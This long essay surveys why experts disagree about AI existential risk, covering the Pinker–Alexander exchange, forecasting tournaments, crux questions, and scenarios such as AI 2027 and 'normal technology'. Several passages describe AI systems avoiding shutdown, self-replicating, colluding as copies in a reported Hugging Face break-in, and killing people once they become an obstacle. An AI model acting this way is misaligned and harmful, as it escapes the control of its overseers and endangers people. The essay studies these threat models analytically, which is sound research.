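Pinker's favourite example to criticise is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips because making them is its only goal. He argued in 2022 that intelligence means balancing many goals, and that worrying about a machine told simply to "cure cancer" misleads people about the risk. Mitchell makes the complementary claim that a superintelligence would understand what people want.

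Pinker's criticism gained some support from how the technology developed, because companies train language models on human writing and do not give them one simple goal. The moderator of the Harvard event asked Soares whether such training makes language models better at interpreting human goals and values. But a machine can know what people want without being disposed to do it, a reply that nobody gave Mitchell in Toronto. Finding out whether training produces that disposition takes experiments, because the definition of intelligence cannot settle it.

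The AI in the *AI 2027* scenario delivers what people want for years and kills them when they become an obstacle, so this scenario also doesn't depend on a machine misunderstanding an order. Pinker can object that it is improbable, but his argument against the paperclip maximiser does not refute it.

### Whether warnings help

Pinker has also argued that warnings of doom are a poor way to make AI safer. In 2022 he named unemployment, discrimination and deception as the real dangers, and expected each to need its own remedies, as falls, fires and drownings do. By 2026 he was worried about the more serious dangers of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without adequate restraints, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his September letter. He wanted careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

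Alexander, who in June put the risk of extinction at 20%, wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow AI development. He and Pinker could support the same inspection of an AI company, but they disagree about whether development has to slow down. Pinker's approach works best for hazards that cause small accidents first, because engineers can study the accidents and fix the fault. In Alexander's scenario, the machine seems safe until it is too late, so engineers have no small accidents to learn from. Alexander therefore has no reason to be reassured by the record of safety engineering. Pinker, however, would need evidence beyond the scenario itself to conclude that the danger is likely.

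### What they conceded

In 2022, Pinker admitted that large language models refuted his intuitions. In September 2026, according to IT之家, he said that he had underestimated how capable the models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the AI race came from the community that had warned about it.

The admission about recklessness weakens his 2018 argument that engineers would not be foolish enough to hand over control to a powerful machine without testing it. If companies are reckless with their current models, their good sense is a weak reason to expect them to be careful with more powerful ones. The admission does not affect his other arguments, since a careless company can cause serious harm without causing extinction. His remark about the community gives him some evidence that warnings can backfire,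 but it does not show that the race would have been slower or safer without them.

Alexander conceded less about AI. He accepted that progress will level off at some point and that current models are worse than people at some tasks, but neither point undermines his main argument. He also agreed that stage debates are bad for finding the truth, which supported Pinker's reason for refusing one.

### What each format rewards

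A stage vote rewards the speakers who move undecided listeners in one evening. Von Wendt thought familiar points, such as that people have always feared new technology, came across more easily in Toronto than unfamiliar arguments about a machine's goals. The main advantage of a stage is that opponents can demand an answer on the spot, but when four speakers share the time, an important reply can easily be left out. The vote also counts together votes cast for different reasons, so LeCun and Mitchell could win it without agreeing on whether superintelligence was coming.

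In an exchange of letters, writers have time to check each other's earlier statements. Aaronson noticed that Pinker's position had changed, and Alexander could quote what Pinker had predicted years earlier. Writers can also admit a mistake without losing an audience vote that evening. But they can choose which arguments to answer, and Pinker's long 2022 reply left out instrumental convergence. The format also suits people with time to read, since Pinker's November letter takes almost an hour.

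Refusing to debate usually benefits the better-known person, who avoids hard questions and loses few readers. Shapira titled one segment of *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* "Does Pinker Owe Us a Debate?" Pinker's refusal led to a fuller argument than a stage debate would probably have allowed, because he explained himself in writing and Alexander replied. If he had only declined, Alexander's supporters would have had good reason to say that he was avoiding them.

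Bets on dated predictions, which Pinker preferred, reward accuracy more directly than any of these. In 2022, Alexander and Marcus had made such bets about what AI would be able to do by 2030. Aaronson was struck that their probabilities were much closer together than their rhetoric.

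## Studies of why the two sides disagree

Pinker and Alexander argued for years but hardly changed their views of the danger from AI. Since 2022, researchers have tried to find out why exchanges like theirs change people's views so little. The Forecasting Research Institute brought skeptics and worried experts together and recorded whether they changed their minds. Others compared arguments from a podcast, studied the ideas about history behind the forecasts, or asked AI experts which safety arguments they knew. Most of this research concerns catastrophe from AI, so it reveals less about people who look forward to a singularity, such as Kurzweil.

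### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other dangers. They made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, with incentives for sharing persuasive arguments.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Four months of discussion changed neither group's views much. The experts also gave higher figures than the superforecasters for other causes of extinction, including nuclear weapons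 and disease, though the gap was widest for AI. Part of the disagreement may therefore have little to do with AI, since people who choose to study disasters may rate all of them as more likely.

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level scores in July 2025. The institute checked the short-range forecasts that September. According to *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an online reference entry in You On AI Field Guide, both groups had badly underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that occurred.

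The experts were less wrong about the Olympiad, which is a modest reason to prefer their view of how fast AI improves and a much weaker reason to prefer their view of extinction risk. The two groups had often agreed about the next few years while disagreeing about the end of the century, so a result that surprised both does little to show which is right about the later period.

Readers of the results suspected that the tournament had not been a fair test of persuasion. Alexander pointed out that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and had to discuss them alongside a dozen other questions. Another critic noticed no participants with much expertise in machine learning, and one participant said that team discussion had dwindled. The institute designed its next study partly to address these complaints.

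### Eleven skeptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in March 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

The 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, came from the tournament, where each had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended many of them, and the institute expected each to put that chance above 10%.

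All participants forecast the probability that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant that humanity dies out, or that for at least a million years either the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year.

The participants then had eight weeks to argue on an online forum and in video calls. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group, and both had to summarise the other's view. Moderators led about 35 of these calls. The skeptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, and most attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

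| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Skeptics before | Skeptics after | Worried before | Worried after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

The two groups' medians moved slightly closer together. The skeptics' median rose but their mean fell, so whether the skeptics became more worried depends on which average is used. At the end, the most worried skeptic (2%) and the least worried member of the other group (2.4%) almost agreed.

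Much of the change in estimates had little to do with the discussions. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of the evidence, specifically of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

The severe definition of existential catastrophe does not explain the gap either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median skeptic gave a probability of 1%, about ten times the skeptics' figure for an existential catastrophe, while the median worried participant gave 32%.

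### Whether they had understood each other

The institute tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first, which Alexander had suggested, was that the groups had not understood each other's arguments. At the end of the study, the institute asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side. Worried participants correctly reported that skeptics think extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. Skeptics could explain why worried participants thought alignment was difficult and why competition might make companies careless.

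Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the explanation. The evidence is stronger for the skeptics than for the other group, because the skeptics did the extra reading and spent more than twice as many hours. A person can also repeat an argument accurately without seeing why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them.

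Small changes of belief are common in studies of this kind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, scholars looked back on collaborations with their academic opponents. About 34% of the answers described a change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% called the matter complicated. However, the scholars were judging their own experience, and someone who has spent years defending a theory has more to lose by abandoning it than a forecaster does.

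### Looking for a crux

The second explanation is that the groups expected different things from AI in the next few years. If so, they should be able to name a crux, a question whose answer would change their minds about the main question. The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas. The institute turned 33 of them into questions that people spent ten minutes each on, and asked for about an hour's work on four.

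A good crux is an event that could change people's minds and has a reasonable chance of happening. An event that would terrify everyone but will almost certainly not happen is a poor crux, because nobody expects to learn much from waiting for it. The institute therefore weighted each possible change of mind by its probability.

The table gives the median answers to some of the questions. Except in the last column on each side, the answers are forecasts about events by 2030.

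| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of the event | Worried: catastrophe if it happens | Skeptics: chance of the event | Skeptics: catastrophe if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
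| Major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year or more | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

For both groups, the most informative question resolving by 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The median skeptic's view would not shift if alignment researchers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants were probably treating their peers as a source of information, since a trusted colleague who changes position may have learned something new. But relying on peers in this way can also preserve a belief in a group if every member is waiting for the others to change their minds first.

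Some popular topics mattered very little. More than half of each group thought faster economic growth had no bearing on the risk. The skeptics thought AI was more likely to solve new mathematical problems (20%) than the worried group did (10%), but neither group would have changed its estimate of the risk by more than a few points whether or not that happened. This may help explain why the mathematical results of 2026 impressed both sides without bringing their views closer together.

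The crux about replication and shutdown was the best one for narrowing the gap. Even so, the institute expected that resolving it would reduce the median pair of opponents' gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points, or roughly 5%.

The individual figures are not very reliable because there were so few participants. The institute asked about replication and shutdown twice, in almost the same words, and the worried group's median was 40% when people had ten minutes and 25% when they had an hour. Several of the rankings could also have come out differently by chance, although the worried group's top-ranked questions still ranked highest when the institute checked for this.

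### How one answer can move both people and widen the gap

An invented example shows why a crux may disappoint. Suppose a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She gives a certain discovery a 40% chance of happening, and would move to 35% if it did. Her present estimate has to be the average of the two possibilities, so

0.4 × 35% + 0.6 × x = 20%

and x, her estimate if the discovery does not happen, is 10%. A skeptic starts at 0.12%, gives the discovery a 1% chance and would move to 1% if it came. The same calculation puts him at about 0.11% if it does not.

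| | Now | The discovery happens | It does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried person | 20% | 35% | 10% |
| Skeptic | 0.12% | 1% | 0.11% |
| Gap in percentage points | about 20 | 34 | about 10 |
| Worried person's estimate divided by the skeptic's | 167 | 35 | 90 |

If the discovery happens, both sides become more worried, and the gap between their estimates grows from about 20 percentage points to 34. Measured as a ratio, however, the estimates move much closer together. The institute measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to ratios, because it considered a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Someone deciding how much to spend on safety might care more about the gap in percentage points.

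The worried person and the skeptic can agree on a test in good faith while each expects the other's estimate to change more. On average, the worried person expects her own estimate to stay at 20%, since otherwise she should already have changed it, and she expects the skeptic's to rise from 0.12% to about 0.5%. The skeptic expects his own to stay at 0.12% on average and hers to fall to about 10%, because he is almost sure that the discovery will not happen.

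The arithmetic also limits how much a skeptic can expect to change their estimate. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a 10% chance of reaching 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. A low starting estimate therefore implies little expected change, even for a skeptic who is not stubborn.

### Replication and shutdown in 2026

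The question is whether METR, called ARC Evals when the participants discussed it, or a similar organisation will conclude by December 31, 2030 that leading models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves without help, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. If that happened, the median skeptic's estimate would rise tenfold, to 1%.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, as METR reported it, does not meet this standard and leaves the question open. OpenAI had started the many copies itself and later contained them, so the incident did not show that the agents could replicate on their own or escape deactivation.

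The reaction to the break-in also illustrates a difficulty the institute had foreseen, that people can give sensible answers to the same question while picturing different events. When asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture a machine holding out against a government, while a skeptic may picture a harmless program that only technically meets the definition. In 2026, people who agreed on the facts of the break-in disagreed over whether it was a loss of control or poor security. If METR answers "yes", the same argument could start again unless its report also makes clear how dangerous the behaviour was.

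### Agreement over a thousand years

The institute's third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the long term, had more support. Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to come. Asked whether AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains of thought by 2100, the median skeptic gave a 90% chance and the median worried participant 88%. These skeptics therefore held very different views from Searle or Floridi, and their reasons cannot represent those of people who think such machines are impossible or too unlikely to plan for.

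The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The median date they gave for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics. Many skeptics thought an AI would need a capable body as well as a capable mind to do great harm. Vox, reporting on the study in March 2024, noted that machines were still worse than people at tasks such as flipping a pancake. The groups also differed over how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

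The two sides' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The median skeptic saw a 30% chance, and the median worried participant a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) made this its main point in presenting the research. Part of the agreement comes from the broader question, which also counts outcomes that people could recover from. The forecasts still show that many of these skeptics had more doubt about how soon AI would cause serious harm than about whether it ever would, and one of them said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

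However, a difference of four centuries matters for policy. A skeptic who expects the danger in 2450 can reasonably want research now and restrictions later, because people will know far more about the machines by then.

### Which claim is extraordinary

The last explanation was a difference of worldview. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for a very long time. The worried participants started from the extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the continents. They also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics thought a poor guide to the future.

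Vox described the disagreement as a dispute over the burden of proof. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the skeptics thought the extraordinary claim was that machines would kill everyone, while the other group thought it was that people would go on living safely alongside something smarter than themselves.

Humanity has never lived alongside a more capable species, so its long survival is weak evidence of how it would fare if it did. The comparison with mammoths leaves out that people design AI systems, test them and decide whether to build more, while mammoths had no such control over humans. Someone who accepts both objections has less reason to be confident in either starting point, but still needs some starting point to give a numerical estimate.

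Worldview is also the hardest of the four explanations to test. The institute could check whether people understood an argument and calculate what a crux would change. But almost any disagreement that remains after such tests can be called a difference in worldview, which describes the people without explaining how they came to differ.

### Transformationalists and skeptics

Fisher and Severini looked to ideas about history for an explanation of the disagreement. They divide people in the dispute first by whether they think AI will transform society, and then by how they deal with uncertainty. Their evidence comes from the writings of futurists, philosophers and economists, not from a survey.

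| | Weak form | Strong form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | Transformation is likely, if progress continues and superintelligence is feasible (Bostrom) | Transformation is inevitable (Kurzweil) |
| Skeptics | Long-range forecasts are worth making, but believers use the wrong model (Modis) | Nobody can usefully forecast so far ahead (the philosopher Margaret Boden, the economist Daron Acemoglu) |

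Strong transformationalists are certain about the future, while strong skeptics refuse to predict it, so "strong" has a different meaning in each row. Acemoglu, for instance, limited his estimate of AI's economic effects to ten years. Kurzweil and Modis argued for years over exponentials and S-curves, but both assumed that a curve fitted to the past can be used to predict the distant future, an assumption Acemoglu rejects.

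The classification fits some people badly. Fisher and Severini call Vinge a strong transformationalist because he treated the singularity as inevitable, but his 1993 paper also described a future in which it never comes.

They argue that everyone in the dispute must take a position on three questions, knowingly or not:

1. Can people build an intelligence that is not biological, and would they recognise it?
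2. How far into the past and future should a forecast reach?
3. Will technology grow exponentially, advance steadily or stagnate?

On the third question, they compare how fast new ideas overcome bottlenecks with how fast new bottlenecks appear. If ideas overcome them faster, each success makes the next one easier and the result is a singularity. If the rates are equal, progress is steady, and if bottlenecks appear faster, it stagnates.

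Fisher and Severini say that none of the three questions allows a scientific proof, so knowing how AI works gives an expert no special authority over the answers. This argument is most convincing for the second question, since no experiment can establish how much of history a forecaster should count. It is least convincing for the third, because better data could improve Cunningham and colleagues' very uncertain measurement of how strongly better AI speeds up AI research.

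They also place a heavy burden on transformationalists, who in their view must show that artificial intelligence is feasible, that history follows a constant pattern and that growth will be exponential. A defender of Good can reject the second requirement, because a self-improving machine would be a new cause that doesn't depend on an old trend. Noah Smith's argument likewise requires only steady progress for machines to surpass people in most fields.

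Their warning about circular evidence is harder to dismiss. Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on surveys of experts, but some of those experts may have taken their predicted dates from the same tradition. If so, the survey results would be an old assumption presented as new data. The belief may even be partly self-fulfilling, because companies and governments that think AGI is inevitable race to build it before their rivals do.

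### What podcast guests disagree about

Another approach is to find the exact point at which arguments already made in public diverge. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did this in *Why They Disagree*, using the Lex Fridman Podcast, which features long interviews, often with AI researchers and executives. The study first appeared in December 2025, and the September 2026 version covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

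Two language models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third compared the results and chose or combined them. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and value judgements. Many were premises that the argument needed but the guest had not stated.

For existential risk, the method produced 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. The models compared every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and classified 82% of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then searched each contradictory pair for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else.

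| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Guests cited facts more often than anything else but seldom disagreed about them. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI capabilities will grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, and whether well-behaved AI systems could repair the damage a bad one does. LeCun says that countermeasures have followed every earlier technology. Yampolskiy replies that this history doesn't help with a disaster that allows no second chance.

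Koçak and colleagues see a contrast between design and emergence across the whole debate. Optimists tend to treat AI as a product whose makers decide its goals, while pessimists tend to treat it as a process whose results its makers cannot foresee.

The same method gave a different result for AI companionship. Guests seemed to disagree more about values and about what counts as a real relationship, although the sample was too small to be sure. This is a useful check on the method, which would reveal little if it attributed every dispute to disagreements about causes and forecasts.

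The 9,182 pairs all come from 193 conclusions, so the evidence is smaller than the number of pairs suggests. One unusual guest can affect about a hundred pairs, which Koçak and colleagues allowed for when they calculated their margins of error. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, which supports the first stage of the method but does not test whether the models classified the disagreements correctly. One interviewer also chose the guests, many of whom work in technology. A podcast with more labour organisers or theologians might have revealed more conflict over values.

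Koçak and colleagues say their result agrees with the adversarial collaboration, since both found that the sides differ more over causes and predictions than over morals. Forecasts mattered a great deal on the podcast but explained little of the gap in 2023. These findings need not conflict, because the institute's cruxes had to resolve by 2030, whereas a podcast guest can predict what superintelligence will do whenever it arrives. The institute's participants, too, disagreed most about what would happen after 2030.

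### Whether skeptics simply do not know the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their objections to AI safety and their knowledge of its main ideas. The experts fell into two groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may be unable to control. Still, 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

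Only 21% of the experts surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument Pinker's readers complained he had missed. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field suggested that safety researchers start by explaining the basic concepts.

The causation could run the other way, because someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to learn the vocabulary. Familiarity may also come from working among people who are already worried about the danger. The survey measured knowledge and opinion only once, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations. Its sample of 111 experts is also too small to represent the field.

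The adversarial collaboration comes closer to a test, because its skeptics studied the arguments for weeks and hardly changed their estimates. But the institute had recruited them because they already held a firm view and had defended it well. People with no settled opinion may react differently, as newcomers did at the Harvard event.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the researchers who had thought least about the subject were as worried as the rest, which gives little support to the idea that ignorance produces skepticism.

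These results are consistent if unfamiliarity explains some people's doubts but not those of skeptics who have studied the case. A person who has never heard of instrumental convergence may change their mind on learning about it. Skeptics who can already explain it will probably want to see a machine behave that way before changing theirs. Those in the 2023 study said such demonstrations would sway them more than further theory.

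## Positions between the two sides and attempts at agreement

The skeptics and worried experts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration learned to state each other's case but still disagreed. Some people outside that project have proposed a forecast between an intelligence explosion and ordinary progress. Others have looked for policies that both sides could support for different reasons, and a few have tried to change how the two sides argue. Each attempt requires both sides to give something up, often one more than the other.

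### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, agreed that AI could surpass people at nearly everything but doubted that a single machine mind would do it. He argued that companies already develop AI by automating one task after another, such as designing a chip or testing a program, and that each automated task becomes a service other developers can use. AI can also take over more of the tasks involved in building new services, which can speed up progress. This feedback runs through a whole industry and doesn't require any program to rewrite itself. Together, the services could eventually do anything a person can, although none of them would need long-term goals.

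Drexler accepts Good's feedback loop, in which AI helps build better AI, but does not think it requires a single self-improving machine. To accept his forecast, Yudkowsky would have to give up the idea of one AI that far surpasses everyone else. Pinker, who expects only better gadgets, would have to accept that those gadgets could collectively do science better than people.

Critics object that customers want agents, because an assistant that plans and finishes a whole project saves them from connecting fifty services themselves. AI companies now sell such assistants. Drexler can answer that an agent may still have a limited task that ends. The Hugging Face break-in is a difficult case for him, because hundreds of agents with a limited task cooperated in it. He had argued that developers could easily prevent AI systems from colluding, partly by making them different from one another. Copies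 of one model lack that variety, so the incident shows a danger in how companies now build agents more than a flaw in his argument.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from AI, in which disaster comes abruptly, from accumulative ones, in which smaller harms add up until society collapses. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario, in which AI assistants manipulate people, attackers exploit weak digital and biological defences, surveillance erodes trust, the economy becomes unstable and people lose rights. Each harm leaves institutions less able to cope with the next.

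In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues described a related process they call gradual disempowerment. AI replaces workers, produces more and more of culture and takes over the work of government. Institutions then no longer depend on people and slowly stop serving them.

If Kasirzadeh is right, the harms that Gebru studies are early stages of the catastrophe that Bostrom fears, and work on either is also work on the other. People who care mainly about present harms would then have to accept that these could end a civilisation, and those who fear a sudden takeover would have to accept that building machines that follow instructions would not be enough to prevent disaster.

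Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse. People in them watch their society decay and hardly resist. For example, if AI destroys 5% of the strength of a country's institutions every year, 21% is left after thirty years without repair, but 74% is left if people restore 4% a year. The forecast therefore depends on the difference between damage and repair, and leaving out repair amounts to assuming the outcome.

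Kulveit's side can reasonably reply that disempowerment also weakens resistance, since workers can strike only while somebody needs their work. Jedlička also does not estimate the strength of the listed social forces, which include protest, lock-in and people's attachment to AI companions. The list is a reason to be less confident in gradual decline, but it doesn't make any other outcome likely.

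Jedlička adds the idea of a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause because they expect superintelligence, whether or not it arrives. Events in 2026 offer small examples. A man who had written about human extinction attacked Altman's home, and governments held talks on superintelligence although nobody had built it yet.

### Normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor proposed a widely discussed alternative to the singularity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not imply that its effects will be small. They reject treating AI as "a separate species" that acts on its own.

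Their argument rests on the steps between an invention and its effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on the essay, Narayanan gives an example from programming. Researchers invent large language models, a company builds a code editor around one, individuals make simple apps with it, and eventually software adapts to the needs of each user. Each step can happen only so fast, because companies need time to make a model reliable enough to sell, people need time to learn new habits, and organisations and laws change more slowly still.

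If these four steps take 2, 3, 5 and 20 years, and AI makes invention ten times as fast, the whole process takes 28.2 years instead of 30. Narayanan and Kapoor pay little attention to recursive self-improvement because it speeds up the step that was already quick.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the thesis as a claim about cause and effect. It argues that AI helps or harms people when somebody deploys it, and that deployment gives companies, users and governments many chances to intervene. It mentions American air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the drawbacks of the delay. It also reports that less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. The share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from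 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

Those figures are old, but the contrast between research and daily life has lasted. A columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* notes that OpenAI has released 722 manuscripts claiming to answer 377 open questions in mathematics, while the columnist's bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a money transfer.

A believer can reply that the later steps are slow because people carry them out. A business has to reorganise work around a new tool, but it would need much less reorganisation if it could hire an AI that learns the job as a new employee does. AI would then shorten the twenty-year step in the calculation above as well as the two-year one. Narayanan and Kapoor expect regulation, liability and institutional habits to remain, and no AI capability removes those by itself.

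The claim that risks arise at deployment was harder to defend after the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's own test. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that giving an agent a route to the internet is already a form of deployment. But a regulator who waited for a product to reach the market would have missed the break-in.

### How far normal technology is a middle position

Narayanan and Kapoor say their view counts as skeptical only in "the Silicon Valley bubble", and they suggest it may already be the middle ground readers want. This is fair on economic change, because they expect AI to automate most mental work in the long run, which goes well beyond what many skeptics accept.

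They are closer to Floridi on superintelligence, since one of their premises is that it is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". Believers who adopted their view would have to give up the central prediction, while skeptics would only have to stop expecting AI to remain unimportant.

Critics dispute the name from both sides. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that "normal" is the wrong word for steady progress over some decades toward machines that can replace people in most of what they do. Watters (2026), a critic of the technology, rejects the label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to an American university series on AI in education. A review in the law journal Jotwell predicts that the phrase will lead to "constructive misinterpretation". Some readers take it to mean that nothing much will happen, and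 Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. They found this strange because their argument assumes that models keep getting better.

The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and admits wanting the same. Like the religious comparison, this does not count against the essay's argument.

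### The AI 2027 scenario

Two weeks before that essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds AI systems to speed up AI research. By March 2027 it has a program that surpasses the best human programmers and works thirty times as fast. AI then surpasses people at the rest of AI research, and superintelligence arrives within the year, while the United States and China race each other. Whether humanity survives depends on whether the company's AI systems share human aims.

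| | *AI 2027* | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| What mainly limits progress | The ability of AI to do research, until it can do all of it | Products, habits, institutions and the need to learn from real use |
| Effect of recursive self-improvement | Superintelligence, soon after AI takes over the research | Better models, which still meet the same outside limits |
| Time until life changes radically | Years | Decades |
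| Main protection | Solving alignment before the machines become too capable | Control over how people use AI, and institutions that can absorb shocks |

MacKenzie writes in *Live Debate* that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation invited an author from each side to an online debate on May 6, 2025. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, spoke for *AI 2027* and Kapoor for normal technology. dkalish reports in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that Lifland called Kapoor's slower path plausible but less likely. Both wanted companies to reveal more about what their models can do and governments to be better prepared for shocks such as job losses.

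Kapoor expected many people to find lasting jobs in checking what AI does, but Lifland thought this would be a short transition because machines would soon do the checking better. In the scenario, fear of China leads the American government to counter slow adoption by setting up special economic zones free of the usual obstacles. dkalish found the normal technology essay weak on this rivalry, which gives governments a motive to remove barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to last.

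### How *AI 2027*'s predictions have fared

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as predicted.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
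| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace delays its dates by less than the title suggests. In the scenario, the rapid rise to superintelligence began 21 months after publication and ended at 33 months. Dividing both by 0.65 gives about 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved that period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

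The figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and graded. When the authors averaged individual predictions rather than categories, the mean was 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. They had also drawn one important graph incorrectly in 2025. The length of coding tasks that AI could do grew at 66% of the pace predicted in the published graph, but at 104% of the pace in the corrected version. Other people might grade the predictions less kindly, though the authors published every prediction and its result.

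A reply on the blog Second Thoughts, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, says that revenue has moved further ahead of the scenario since the grading. The scenario imagined a leading company worth $2.5 trillion in 2026. In September of that year, Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) reported that Anthropic hoped to be valued at $2 trillion when it went public.

None of this shows which worldview is right. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capabilities to advance quickly, and *AI 2027* predicts that the economy will adopt AI gradually until machines automate AI research. The two forecasts diverge once that happens, and it had not happened when the authors did their grading.

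### Why the truth need not lie halfway

Splitting the difference between one expert's 2030 and another's 2090 to get 2060 is reasonable when both are measuring the same thing with some error, but less reasonable when they disagree about how the world works. Suppose one believes that automated research leads quickly to strong AGI, and the other believes that it does not. The percentages below are invented.

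| When strong AGI arrives | Fast view | Slow view | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2035 | 60% | 5% | 32.5% |
| 2036 to 2065 | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Later or never | 20% | 85% | 52.5% |

The middle period ranks as the least likely of the three. Similarly, Narayanan and Kapoor expect that if they are wrong, they will be "wrong wholesale" rather than slightly wrong.

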